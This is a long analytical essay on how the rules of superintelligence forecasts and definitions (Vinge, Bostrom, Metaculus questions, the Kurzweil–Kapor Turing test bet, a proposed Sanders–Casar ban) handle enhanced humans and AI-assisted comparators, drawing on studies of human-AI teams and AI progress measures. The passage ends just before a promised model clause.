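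Bostrom also thought healthy people could get most of the benefits from a screen. The retina can transmit nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large area of the brain is specialised for interpreting visual information. An implant that delivered information faster would help little unless the rest of the brain could keep up. Improving every part involved would mean replacing most of the brain with a computer, and anyone able to build that computer would already have a human-level AI that could work without being implanted in anyone. He did not expect people to download knowledge from one another's brains, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

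The medical objection may weaken, because companies could develop safer electrodes to treat patients, and healthy people could then adopt them. Bostrom's comparison with the retina is also incomplete, because the retina only carries information into the brain, and people send information out much more slowly. An architect can picture a building in a moment but may need hours to draw it, and an implant that read the picture directly could save most of that time.

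*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that hands and mouths are the main obstacle. It estimates that people process information at only about 10 bits per second in activities as different as typing, playing video games and memorising cards. If the limit is inside the brain, Neuralink's first patient was already close to it. But the estimate is based on what people express or do, so it may miss some of the detail in the architect's mental picture.

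A person linked to a computer could still be better than either alone for a while, if each had abilities the other lacked. This happened in chess. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a human working with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. The best programs are now so far ahead that a human partner has little to add. These players did without implants, which supports Bostrom's point about screens. One *SRG 4* reader similarly noted that cavalry gained an enormous military advantage without any physical link between the brains of rider and horse.

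*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) models one limit on implants mathematically, for decisions that need a person's genuine consent. The model assumes that the person's own brain must do the thinking that makes the consent valid and must also handle any information exchanged with the machine. If the brain's capacity is *H* and the necessary exchange is *F*, then *F* cannot exceed *H*. The thinking available for consent is *g*(*H*, *F*), which increases with both quantities, so it cannot exceed *g*(*H*, *H*), however powerful the machine is.

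Kitamura concludes that implants alone would not let people keep up with advanced AI, and considers adding brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura's model uses no experimental data, and its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption about where the thinking must happen. The model limits only the decisions to which a person must genuinely consent, not the combined processing power of person and machine, so someone who accepted every answer from the machine could still get outstanding results.

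### Whose performance is it?

Readers of *SRG 4* disagreed about a person in roughly this position. One argued that a team of humans with increasingly good AI could become superintelligent without limit. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would come from the AI. A third thought the human would still matter by supplying initiative and covering fields where the AI was weak. Vinge reported a similar idea from the writer David Brin, who imagined the computer providing processing power and the human desires and goals.

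A removal test can help settle such disagreements. Researchers give the same problems, or equally hard ones, to the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together, then calculate how much the joint score falls when they remove either partner. The table shows three invented results on a test of 100 problems.

| Situation | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Loss without the AI | Loss without the person |
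|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a limited tool | 70 | 20 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Strong AI with a helpful partner | 40 | 80 | 85 | 45 | 5 |
| Strong AI with an unhelpful partner | 40 | 80 | 70 | 30 | −10 |

In the first row, the achievement is mainly the expert's. In the second, the person helps, but the AI would do almost as well alone. In the third, the score would be 10 points higher without the person.

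The two losses in the second row add up to 50, although the pair solved 85 problems. If the pair solved every problem that at least one of them could solve alone, either could have solved the remaining 35. It isn't obvious who should get credit for those 35. One method from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what each partner adds when joining first and when joining second. The person adds 40 if she starts alone and 5 if she joins the AI, so she gets credit for 22.5 problems. The AI gets credit for the other 62.5.

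A forecasting judge seldom needs to divide the credit this precisely. It matters more whether the person or the AI would meet the definition of superintelligence alone. If the AI would, a superintelligent AI exists, whoever is using it. If the person would, her tools are irrelevant and she is a candidate under an any-route rule. If only the pair would, an AI-only question stays open, and the answer to an any-route question depends on whether its writer counts the pair as one mind. In 1998, Bostrom excluded companies from his definition of superintelligence, and a woman consulting an AI on a screen seems more like a small company than a single intellect.

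The same test works for implants, provided researchers remove the right thing. An implant that stimulates the hippocampus can't solve any problems alone, so it scores zero by itself and its benefit shows up only in the person's performance. It is reasonable to call someone with this implant an enhanced person. If an implant instead connects someone to an AI in a data centre, researchers could disconnect it and give the AI the same problems through a screen. If the AI did just as well, the implant would only be carrying information between the person and the AI. If Dana's implant were of this kind, the superintelligence would be the AI in the data centre.

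Switching off an implant may not reveal what its user could do before surgery. She may have stopped practising some skills, or the operation may have damaged her brain. Researchers should therefore test her before the operation as well, and let her practise with the implant off.

### The copying argument

Suppose a forecasting question about superintelligence resolves yes only if an AI far outperforms the best humans, and those humans may use any tools they like, including the same AI. A person can always submit the AI's answer unchanged, so if the AI scores 80, she can score at least 80, and more if she can correct some of its mistakes. The AI can therefore never outperform her, however intelligent it becomes, and the question can never resolve yes.

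Including people who use AI in the comparator reflects how people really work, but it creates a serious problem. If those people can copy the AI being judged, it can never outperform them, so the correct probability of superintelligence is zero whatever the AI's abilities. A baseline fixed at a particular date avoids this because people can then copy only older AI.

The argument also assumes that copying the AI's answer takes no time. If an AI answers in one second and a person takes another thirty to read and submit the answer, the AI alone can finish about thirty times as many tasks in a day. A question that measured output per day could therefore resolve yes. The person must also be able to give the AI all the information it needs, which is easy for a written exam and much harder for a patient with a vague pain.

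Finally, people working with an AI must know when to accept its answers. An AI might get 80 of 100 questions right, and a user might change ten of its answers. If she corrects three mistakes but replaces six right answers with wrong ones, the pair scores 77, which is worse than the AI alone. She can improve on the AI's score without being better than it overall, as long as she is right more often than it is on the answers she changes.

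### How well people use AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The AI in those experiments is now very old, but the last finding suggests that better AI won't automatically produce better teams.

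*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025) followed nearly the same plan as the removal test. It had 20 clinicians consider 302 difficult cases from published reports. Two clinicians read each case and first listed possible diagnoses without help. One then used search engines and standard medical resources, while the other could also use AMIE, a medical AI developed by Google. The correct diagnosis was among the top ten in about 34 percent of cases when clinicians worked unaided, 44 percent with search, and 52 percent with AMIE. AMIE alone reached 59 percent, so although it helped the clinicians, they would have done better by using its list unchanged.

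Members of the public can do much worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Given the descriptions directly, the AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. They often left important details out of their messages or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. An AI that asked better questions might have avoided some of these failures.

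Combining human and AI judgements can still improve accuracy. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled doctors' and several AI models' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. However, a formula combined their answers, so no doctor had to decide whether to trust the AI.

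These studies weaken the copying argument as a description of typical users. A judge who compared an AI with ordinary people using it might well find that the AI alone did better. But the argument remains strong when the AI is compared with the best human performance, because only one person has to be willing to copy all of the AI's answers. Anyone who had bet against superintelligence could hire someone to do this. The rules of the 2002 bet between Kapor and Kurzweil ban machine aid, which prevents this.

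### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Reference books and search engines raise a milder version of the same problem, as a study published in October 2026 illustrates. Microsoft tested an AI system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI had to ask questions, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results arrived, instead of reading a complete summary. Generalist physicians worked through cases in the same way.

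According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83 percent of cases. The physicians did so in 22 percent without references and 36 percent with them. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the references as textbooks and the internet. The last row below adds what the copying argument implies if physicians could also use MAI-DxO.

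| What physicians may use | Physicians' accuracy | AI's accuracy | AI's accuracy relative to physicians' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 times |
| Textbooks and the internet | 36% | 83% | 2.3 times |
| MAI-DxO, copying every answer | 83% | 83% | Equal |

The AI is the same in every row, but its lead depends on what the physicians were allowed to consult. Someone who reported only that lead could describe the AI as almost four times as accurate as physicians, or as no better.

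This makes it easy to misread progress over time. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that an earlier version was right in up to 85 percent of cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. Those physicians could not consult textbooks, colleagues or AI. In the main 2026 comparison, the AI's rate was a little over twice the physicians' rate. The main change was that the physicians could look things up, but a reader who saw only the two ratios might think that doctors were catching up.

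Besides the limit on references, the physicians worked individually, and EconoTimes notes that the study did not include specialist teams. A generalist would normally refer a patient with a rare disease of the nervous system to a neurologist. The cases were also unusually hard. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent, 1.7 times the physicians' 47 percent.

The title of Microsoft AI's announcement of the results, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), therefore goes further than the comparison supports. The study shows that the AI is much better than a generalist with a library at diagnosing difficult written cases. To show that it surpasses the best humans, Microsoft would need to test it against leading specialists in each disease, preferably working together. Even if it beat them, it would be only what Bostrom calls a domain-specific superintelligence, a category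 in which Erler and Müller include chess programs.

### Finding people who will work without AI

The removal test needs a score for people working alone, which researchers are finding harder to get. METR ran into this problem while studying programmers. In its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

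METR then began a larger trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have helped a lot with these tasks, so leaving them out would make the tools look less useful than they were. The people who still volunteer to work without AI may also be unusual, since some may be excellent programmers who don't need help and others may never have learned to use AI well.

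Higher pay would persuade some people to take part, but it can't guarantee that they will follow the rules. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers hired online to summarise texts had used AI. Researchers can prevent this by supervising participants in person, but that costs much more. They also have to decide what counts as AI. Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the results, so a physician allowed to use the internet may get help from an AI without looking for it.

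People who agree to work without AI, and honestly do so, may have lost some of their skill through using it earlier. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads might explain part of the fall.

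If the doctors did lose skill, a removal test would exaggerate how much the AI adds, because they have become worse at working without it. Letting them practise without the AI first might help, but nobody knows how long they would need. Researchers could instead test people before they start using AI, though there are probably few professional programmers left who haven't started.

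## How the rules change a forecast's probability and date

If enhanced humans can count as the superintelligence, a forecast's probability rises or stays the same. It falls or stays the same if they are added to the people an AI must surpass. Both effects are tiny if AI improves quickly and the deadline is near, but they can be large if AI progress stops or if the people in the comparison use AI themselves.

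### Adding a second route

An any-route question resolves yes if an AI qualifies by the deadline, or if an enhanced human qualifies and no AI does. These two outcomes can't both happen, so their probabilities add up:

any-route probability = P(an AI qualifies) + P(an enhanced human qualifies and no AI does)

The second term leaves out futures in which both qualify, because the first term already includes them. If the two routes are independent, meaning that success on one does not change the probability of success on the other, the second term is the probability that AI does not qualify multiplied by the probability that an enhanced human does.

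If the chance is, for illustration, 60 percent for AI and 2 percent for an enhanced human, counting enhanced humans adds 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.8 percentage points, for a total of 60.8 percent. Nobody can forecast superintelligence precisely enough for that difference to matter. If the chance is 30 percent for AI and 20 percent for an enhanced human, counting enhanced humans adds 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percentage points. The total is then 44 percent, almost one and a half times the forecast for AI alone.

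The any-route date is the earlier of the dates on which an AI and an enhanced human first qualify. If an AI qualifies in 2035 and an enhanced human in 2060, the date is 2035 under either rule. But forecasters don't know the dates, so they usually quote a median, the year by which they think the probability reaches 50 percent. To get the any-route median, they have to combine the two routes' probabilities for each year rather than take the earlier of the two medians. The illustrative table below combines them for two forecasters who agree about enhancement but not about AI, again treating the routes as independent.

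| Deadline | Chance of an enhanced human | Expects AI soon: AI-only | Expects AI soon: any-route | Doubts AI: AI-only | Doubts AI: any-route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0% | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 2050 | 2% | 80% | 80.4% | 25% | 26.5% |
| 2070 | 20% | 90% | 92% | 40% | 52% |

The forecaster who expects AI soon has a median before 2035 under both rules. The doubter's median falls shortly before 2070 under the any-route rule and some time after 2070 under the AI-only rule. Quoting the doubter's any-route median as a date for AI would overstate their confidence in AI.

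Counting enhanced humans could raise the probabilities in real forecasts by only a limited amount. In July 2025, forecasters on casens's Metaculus question gave a 12.1 percent chance that superintelligent AI would come more than 50 years after weak AGI. If the question had counted enhanced humans, the probability of superintelligence within those 50 years could have risen by at most 12.1 percentage points, even if an enhanced human was certain to qualify whenever AI did not. The forecasters also gave a 25 percent chance of a delay longer than ten years, so the probability within ten years could have risen by up to 25 points, but hardly anyone expects enhancement to produce a superintelligence that soon.

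### When one route affects the other

The two routes are probably not independent. Vinge pointed out that advances in AI will often help people amplify their own intelligence, and vice versa. For example, AI could help biologists find the genetic variants that affect intelligence, or help engineers interpret signals from the brain. A major war could set back both kinds of research.

However, AI that speeds up enhancement doesn't necessarily make the any-route rule more important. An enhanced human changes the answer only in futures where no AI qualifies, and AI would help enhancement most in futures where AI itself was most successful. All three rows below use the same illustrative overall chances, 30 percent for AI and 20 percent for an enhanced human.

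| Connection between the routes | Chance of an enhanced human if an AI qualifies | Chance of an enhanced human if no AI does | Any-route probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful AI greatly helps enhancement | 50% | 7.1% | 35% |
| None | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| Enhancement succeeds only where AI fails | 0% | 28.6% | 50% |

Someone who knows only the two overall chances can therefore conclude that the any-route probability is between 30 and 50 percent. To narrow the range, they need to estimate how likely an enhanced human is to qualify if no AI has.

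A halt to AI development would raise the chance that an enhanced human qualifies as a superintelligence, because enhancement would have more time and might be the only route left. As an illustration, suppose there is a 25 percent chance that governments halt AI development until 2070. Without a halt, AI has an 80 percent chance of qualifying by then, and an enhanced human has a 5 percent chance if AI fails. With a halt, AI still has a 10 percent chance, because someone might break the rules, and an enhanced human has a 30 percent chance if AI fails. The probability of superintelligence by 2070 is then 62.5 percent if the forecast counts only AI and 70 percent if it also counts enhanced humans. The halt scenario accounts for 6.75 of the 7.5 percentage points between them, despite having only a 25 percent chance of happening.

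Vinge doubted that a halt could work. He argued that even if every government feared the outcome, automation's economic and military advantages were so great that any country that banned it would only let someone else get it first. His argument is stronger against a permanent halt than against a long delay, and a delay of 30 years might be enough for enhancement to catch up. But a halt could also slow enhancement if it took away the AI tools that biologists use.

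### How long a rising standard delays AI

Enhanced people in the comparator delay an AI by raising the level it must reach. A simple model shows by how much. Imagine a single scale of ability on which both the AI and the humans it must surpass have a score. *G* is the gap the AI still has to close, including any margin that the definition requires. The AI gains *g* points a year, and the human standard rises by *h* points a year. The gap therefore shrinks by *g* − *h* points a year, and the AI closes it after:

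crossing time = *G* / (*g* − *h*)

If *h* is at least as large as *g*, the AI never catches up. The table shows the results for an illustrative gap of 10 points and an AI that gains 4 points a year.

| Yearly rise in the human standard (*h*) | Crossing time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 years | None |
| 0.1 | 2.56 years | About 23 days |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 10 years | 7.5 years |
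| 4 or more | Never | No crossing |

If the human standard rises much more slowly than AI improves, it barely delays the forecast date, but the delay grows very quickly as the two rates approach each other.

An enhancement might instead raise the standard only once. If a new drug added 1 point, the AI would have to close an 11-point gap, which would take 2.75 years, three months longer than without the drug. An enhancement would delay the date only if it took effect before the AI closed the gap, which rules out embryo selection if an AI qualifies in 2030.

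The model covers one ability, but a superintelligence must outperform people in nearly every intellectual field, so the date depends on the slowest field the definition requires. If the AI gained only 0.5 points a year in some field, it would need 20 years to close a 10-point gap. If the human standard rose by 0.1 points a year, it would need 25 years. That is a five-year delay, compared with 23 days for the fast-improving AI.

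AI progress does seem uneven in this way. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. AI companies have deliberately targeted both subjects. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

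### How fast AI and people are improving

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that an AI has a 50 percent chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Earlier that year, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Time horizons grow about tenfold a year at the newer rate and about 3.3-fold at the older one.

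Nobody has measured anything similar in people. The Flynn effect raised average IQ by about 0.3 points a year in the twentieth century. Existing drugs add at most a few points, and only once. Wider use could raise the average, but only until everyone who benefits is taking them.

These figures have different units, so a forecaster can't put them into the formula. Time horizons are in hours of work, while IQ points show a person's rank among other people. Even two increases in time horizon may not be comparable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

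Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. If so, nobody can say how many points an AI gains each year, which is a serious problem for the formula. It is a less serious problem for the idea of a crossing, because stretching or squeezing the scale can't change whether an AI or a person scored higher on the same test. Rescaling can change how large the lead looks, which matters for any definition that requires a superintelligence to *greatly* exceed the best humans.

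Time horizons also compare AI with the wrong people for a superintelligence forecast. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the human completion times come from contractors who average about five years of relevant experience, working on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. These contractors are skilled but not the best in the world, and they have less background knowledge than someone already working on a project.

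The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But an error as large as the usual variation between individual contractors would make every time horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. If METR had hired contractors who were faster by that factor, AI would have reached each time horizon roughly four months later at the current rate of doubling. This is a one-off delay, like the drug that added 1 point.

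AI may be improving more slowly at real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. Slower AI progress would make human improvement matter more, but OpenAI's time horizon still grew between June and October, and no known enhancement has noticeably improved people's work in four months.

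### People whose tools keep improving

The human standard can rise as quickly as AI improves if the people AI is compared with also use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The newer model raised the standard for AI-assisted people without making anyone more intelligent. The pilot tested only one task, so the speed-up could be very different in other work.

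Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a much larger effect on researchers at Anthropic. The estimate starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's AI models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before. METR thinks AI is probably the main reason this faster pace has continued. Cotra then reasons in three steps:

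- AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If better methods account for the whole acceleration, researchers must be improving them two to three times as fast as before.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times.
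- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more work. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve times. But the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the overall acceleration as about 1.3 to 3 times, and squaring those figures alone gives a range of 1.7 to 9. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

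The effect of faster AI progress depends on the comparator. In the earlier example, doubling the AI's speed to 8 points a year would cut the crossing time from 2.5 years to 1.25, and a human standard rising by 0.1 points a year would then delay it by only six days. But if people use AI, their standard rises faster too. At the extreme, the gap never closes because they can copy the answers of the AI being judged.

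If people may use only AI that is at least six months old, they can still copy the older model's answers. Once AI has passed unaided humans, the newest AI can therefore lead them by at most six months of progress, which is 2 points if AI improves by 4 points a year. If the definition requires a 3-point lead, AI never qualifies while it improves at that speed. If its speed doubles, its lead could reach 4 points and it could qualify. A question with this comparator would therefore measure how fast AI was improving rather than how capable it was.

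### When the choice of rule matters

For a question that closes in 2030, the question's writer should worry much more about AI tools than about implants or embryos. Better AI tools can raise the standard within months, but medical enhancement has little time to produce either a candidate or a stronger comparator.

Rules about medical enhancement matter more for a question that closes in 2070, but mainly to people who think AI might not have qualified by then. In the example of the two forecasters, the any-route rule raised the probability by 12 percentage points for the doubter and by only 2 for the forecaster who expected AI soon.

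A halt to AI would make the candidate rule especially important. Changes in the comparator would matter less unless enhancement improved greatly. If the human standard rose by 0.1 points a year during a 30-year halt, a gap of 10 points would grow to 13. An AI that then gained 4 points a year would need about ten more months to close it, a short delay compared with the halt itself. Iterated embryo selection might raise the standard much further, if it worked.

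The candidate rule also matters for forecasting which route will succeed first, and the any-route formula doesn't show that. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an enhanced human qualifies before 2070 and before any AI does, and that in half of those futures an AI also qualifies before 2070. Counting enhanced humans then adds only 5 points to the probability of superintelligence by 2070, but a government that expected AI to be first would be unprepared in the full 10 percent of futures where an enhanced human came first.

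## How to write and judge the question

In 2002, Kurzweil bet Kapor that by the end of 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. Their rules, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), deal with enhanced humans more fully than any definition discussed so far.

### How the bet works

The mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950. Judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people, all of whom try to seem human. The computer passes if the judges can't reliably pick it out.

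Under the bet's rules, each trial has three judges, one computer and three human "foils". Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories.

The computer then has to meet two conditions. It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the foils. The second condition is fairly strict, because judges who couldn't tell the computer from the foils would be ranking at random, and the computer might come last through bad luck. Each test session has at least three trials, which could reduce the role of luck, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

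A computer could pass without being superintelligent, since the foils don't need to be especially good at anything. But the rules still had to define a candidate and a comparator, as a superintelligence question must.

### Definitions of "Human" and "Computer"

In the bet, a Human is a biological person "whose intelligence has not been enhanced" by machine intelligence, whether external, such as a computer, or internal, such as a brain implant. The person also can't have been genetically enhanced beyond the human level of 2001. A Computer can use any nonbiological technology but can't include a biological human or biological neurons. Emulated neurons are allowed, so an emulated brain could compete as a Computer.

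The judges and the three members of the committee that runs the test must also be Humans. This makes sense for the judges, because an enhanced judge might notice clues that an ordinary one would miss, which would make the test harder without any change to the computer.

The definition of a Human in the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor has several gaps. It doesn't mention drugs, though present evidence suggests this matters little. The ban on external computers is a bigger problem, because it could apply only during the test or to the person's whole life. If it applies to the whole life, someone who had learned mathematics from a computer program would not be a Human. Applying it only during the test is much more sensible, but the foils have to type their answers on a computer, so the committee will still need to decide whether they may use spelling correction or look things up.

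The genetic rule has a similar gap. Parents who choose among embryos don't change any DNA, so embryo selection probably isn't "genetic engineering". It is also unclear whether the human level of 2001 means the average person or the most able one. Neither ambiguity can affect the bet, because anyone who is an adult in 2029 was born long before companies sold IQ predictions for embryos. But either one could affect a question that used the same wording and stayed open until 2070.

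Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change a rule that is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent, and the committee can change it if either man is unavailable. A rule that disqualified everyone who had ever benefited from a computer would be impossible to carry out.

### The bet in 2026

The bet still appears to be unsettled, and no official test session seems to have taken place. On Metaculus, Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asks whether Kurzweil's side will succeed, and 525 forecasters put the chance at 85 percent in October 2025. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, were less confident. In July 2025, they put the chance at 60 percent in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* In November 2025, the chance of AI passing by the deadline stood at 52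 percent in another market, listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

Some of the doubt is about the rules rather than AI. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader argued that no developer will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. An AI asked about its childhood would have to invent one and defend it for two hours. The trader also thought one of the two men might concede without a decisive test.

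Someone had suggested that if the judges identified an AI because it was obviously smarter than a person, Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet by claiming victory. The same Manifold trader disagreed, because Kapor had argued from the start that imitating a human precisely would be difficult. If the trader is right, Kurzweil could lose the bet even if the computer is superintelligent.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

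In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A criminal law needs a clearer definition of superintelligence than a bet does, and the bill's definition has a serious gap.

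Sanders and Casar count only AI systems as superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from before the bill's release, so the ban would not apply to Dana, however able her implant made her. An AI would qualify if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level.

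The sponsors seem to have raised the standard before introducing the bill. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describes AI that exceeds human ability, without mentioning AI that only matches it. Sanders set an even higher standard when he announced the proposal, describing superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

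These differences could decide whether a product is legal. An AI that equalled typical adults at most tasks would meet the summary's definition, but not one that required it to beat them. An AI that beat typical adults but not leading scientists might meet the bill's definition but would not meet Sanders's. Axios notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If so, a ban using the summary's definition might have applied to it immediately.

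Neither the summary nor any of the reports on the bill defines "human cognitive performance". It could mean the performance of typical adults or the best specialists, with or without AI. A company on trial would have a strong incentive to argue that it includes people using the latest AI. If the court agreed, those people could copy the answers of the company's system, so the company could never be guilty under this part of the ban.

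A law also has no closing date, so if courts compared AI with the people alive at the time of each trial, a machine that was illegal in 2035 might become legal in 2070 because enhanced people had caught up with it. Legislators surely don't intend this, and could prevent it by specifying the year of the human baseline and listing the permitted aids.

Other parts of the bill depend less on human performance. The bill would ban any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Enhanced people might be harder to overpower, but a court would not need to compare anyone's test scores. Roll Call describes a further ban on AI with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI has a simpler threshold, which Stan gives as 10^25 or more operations in training. A regulator could check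 that number in a company's records without deciding what humans can do, although it measures the computing used in training rather than what the AI can do.

### A market on enhanced Europeans

People also forecast enhancement itself. Manifold's *Will 25% of EU citizens be cognitively augmented humans by 2040?* resolves yes if there is a scientific or medical consensus that technology lets a quarter of the EU's population think in ways "surpassing the unenhanced human mind". The market stood at 19 percent in April 2025.

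The phrase could mean that each person thinks better than she would without the technology. Coffee might then be enough, since it improves attention a little and far more than a quarter of Europeans drink it. The phrase could also mean that each person surpasses anything an unenhanced mind can do. On that reading, a quarter of Europeans would have to outperform the best living thinkers, so 19 percent looks far too high.

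The criteria mention brain-computer interfaces and calculating circuits joined to the brain only as examples. They exclude devices that introduce delays or need a lot of human involvement, which probably rules out chatbots and phones. If only implants counted, surgeons would have to operate on about 112 million people, or about 8 million a year from 2026 to 2040. So far, the procedure has helped a small number of severely ill patients.

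The judge would also need evidence that nobody routinely collects. Health agencies could count implants, but they don't measure whether each recipient thinks better than an unenhanced person. The author could have asked whether a quarter of EU residents will have a brain implant that doctors did not prescribe for an illness. This would miss other kinds of enhancement, but traders would at least be forecasting the same thing.

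### Six test cases

A question writer can find gaps like these by applying the draft rules to difficult cases. The table shows whether each case could be the candidate if it performed well enough. For the bet, being the candidate means competing as the computer.

| Case | Vinge | Bostrom | casens's Metaculus question | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician on modafinil | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
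| Person linked to an AI | Yes | Yes, if they form one intellect | Only the AI | Only the AI | Only the AI |
| Emulated brain | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Computer made of living neurons | Probably | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Adult selected as an embryo | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company using AI | Possibly, as a network with its users | No in 1998, possibly in 2014 | Only the AI | Only the AI | Only the AI |

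These rules differ most on living neurons. Bostrom's definition allows them, but the bet excludes any computer that contains them. A strict judge would have to disqualify a data centre full of ordinary chips if its owner had connected a single dish of neurons, even if the neurons contributed nothing. A better rule would disqualify a system only if it could not pass without the neurons, which the judge could check with the removal test.

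The rules give much less guidance on which humans to compare the AI with. Under the bet, the mathematician on modafinil counts and the adult selected as an embryo probably does, but the person linked to an AI does not. Casens's 2021 baseline also includes the mathematician, but not someone linked to a newer AI or an adult who was still a child in 2021. It is unclear whether a company's best work counts as something "humans" can do. Vinge, Bostrom and the available descriptions of the bill don't settle any of these cases.

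### A model clause

A writer who wants to forecast the progress of AI could begin with this clause and attach a list of intellectual fields:

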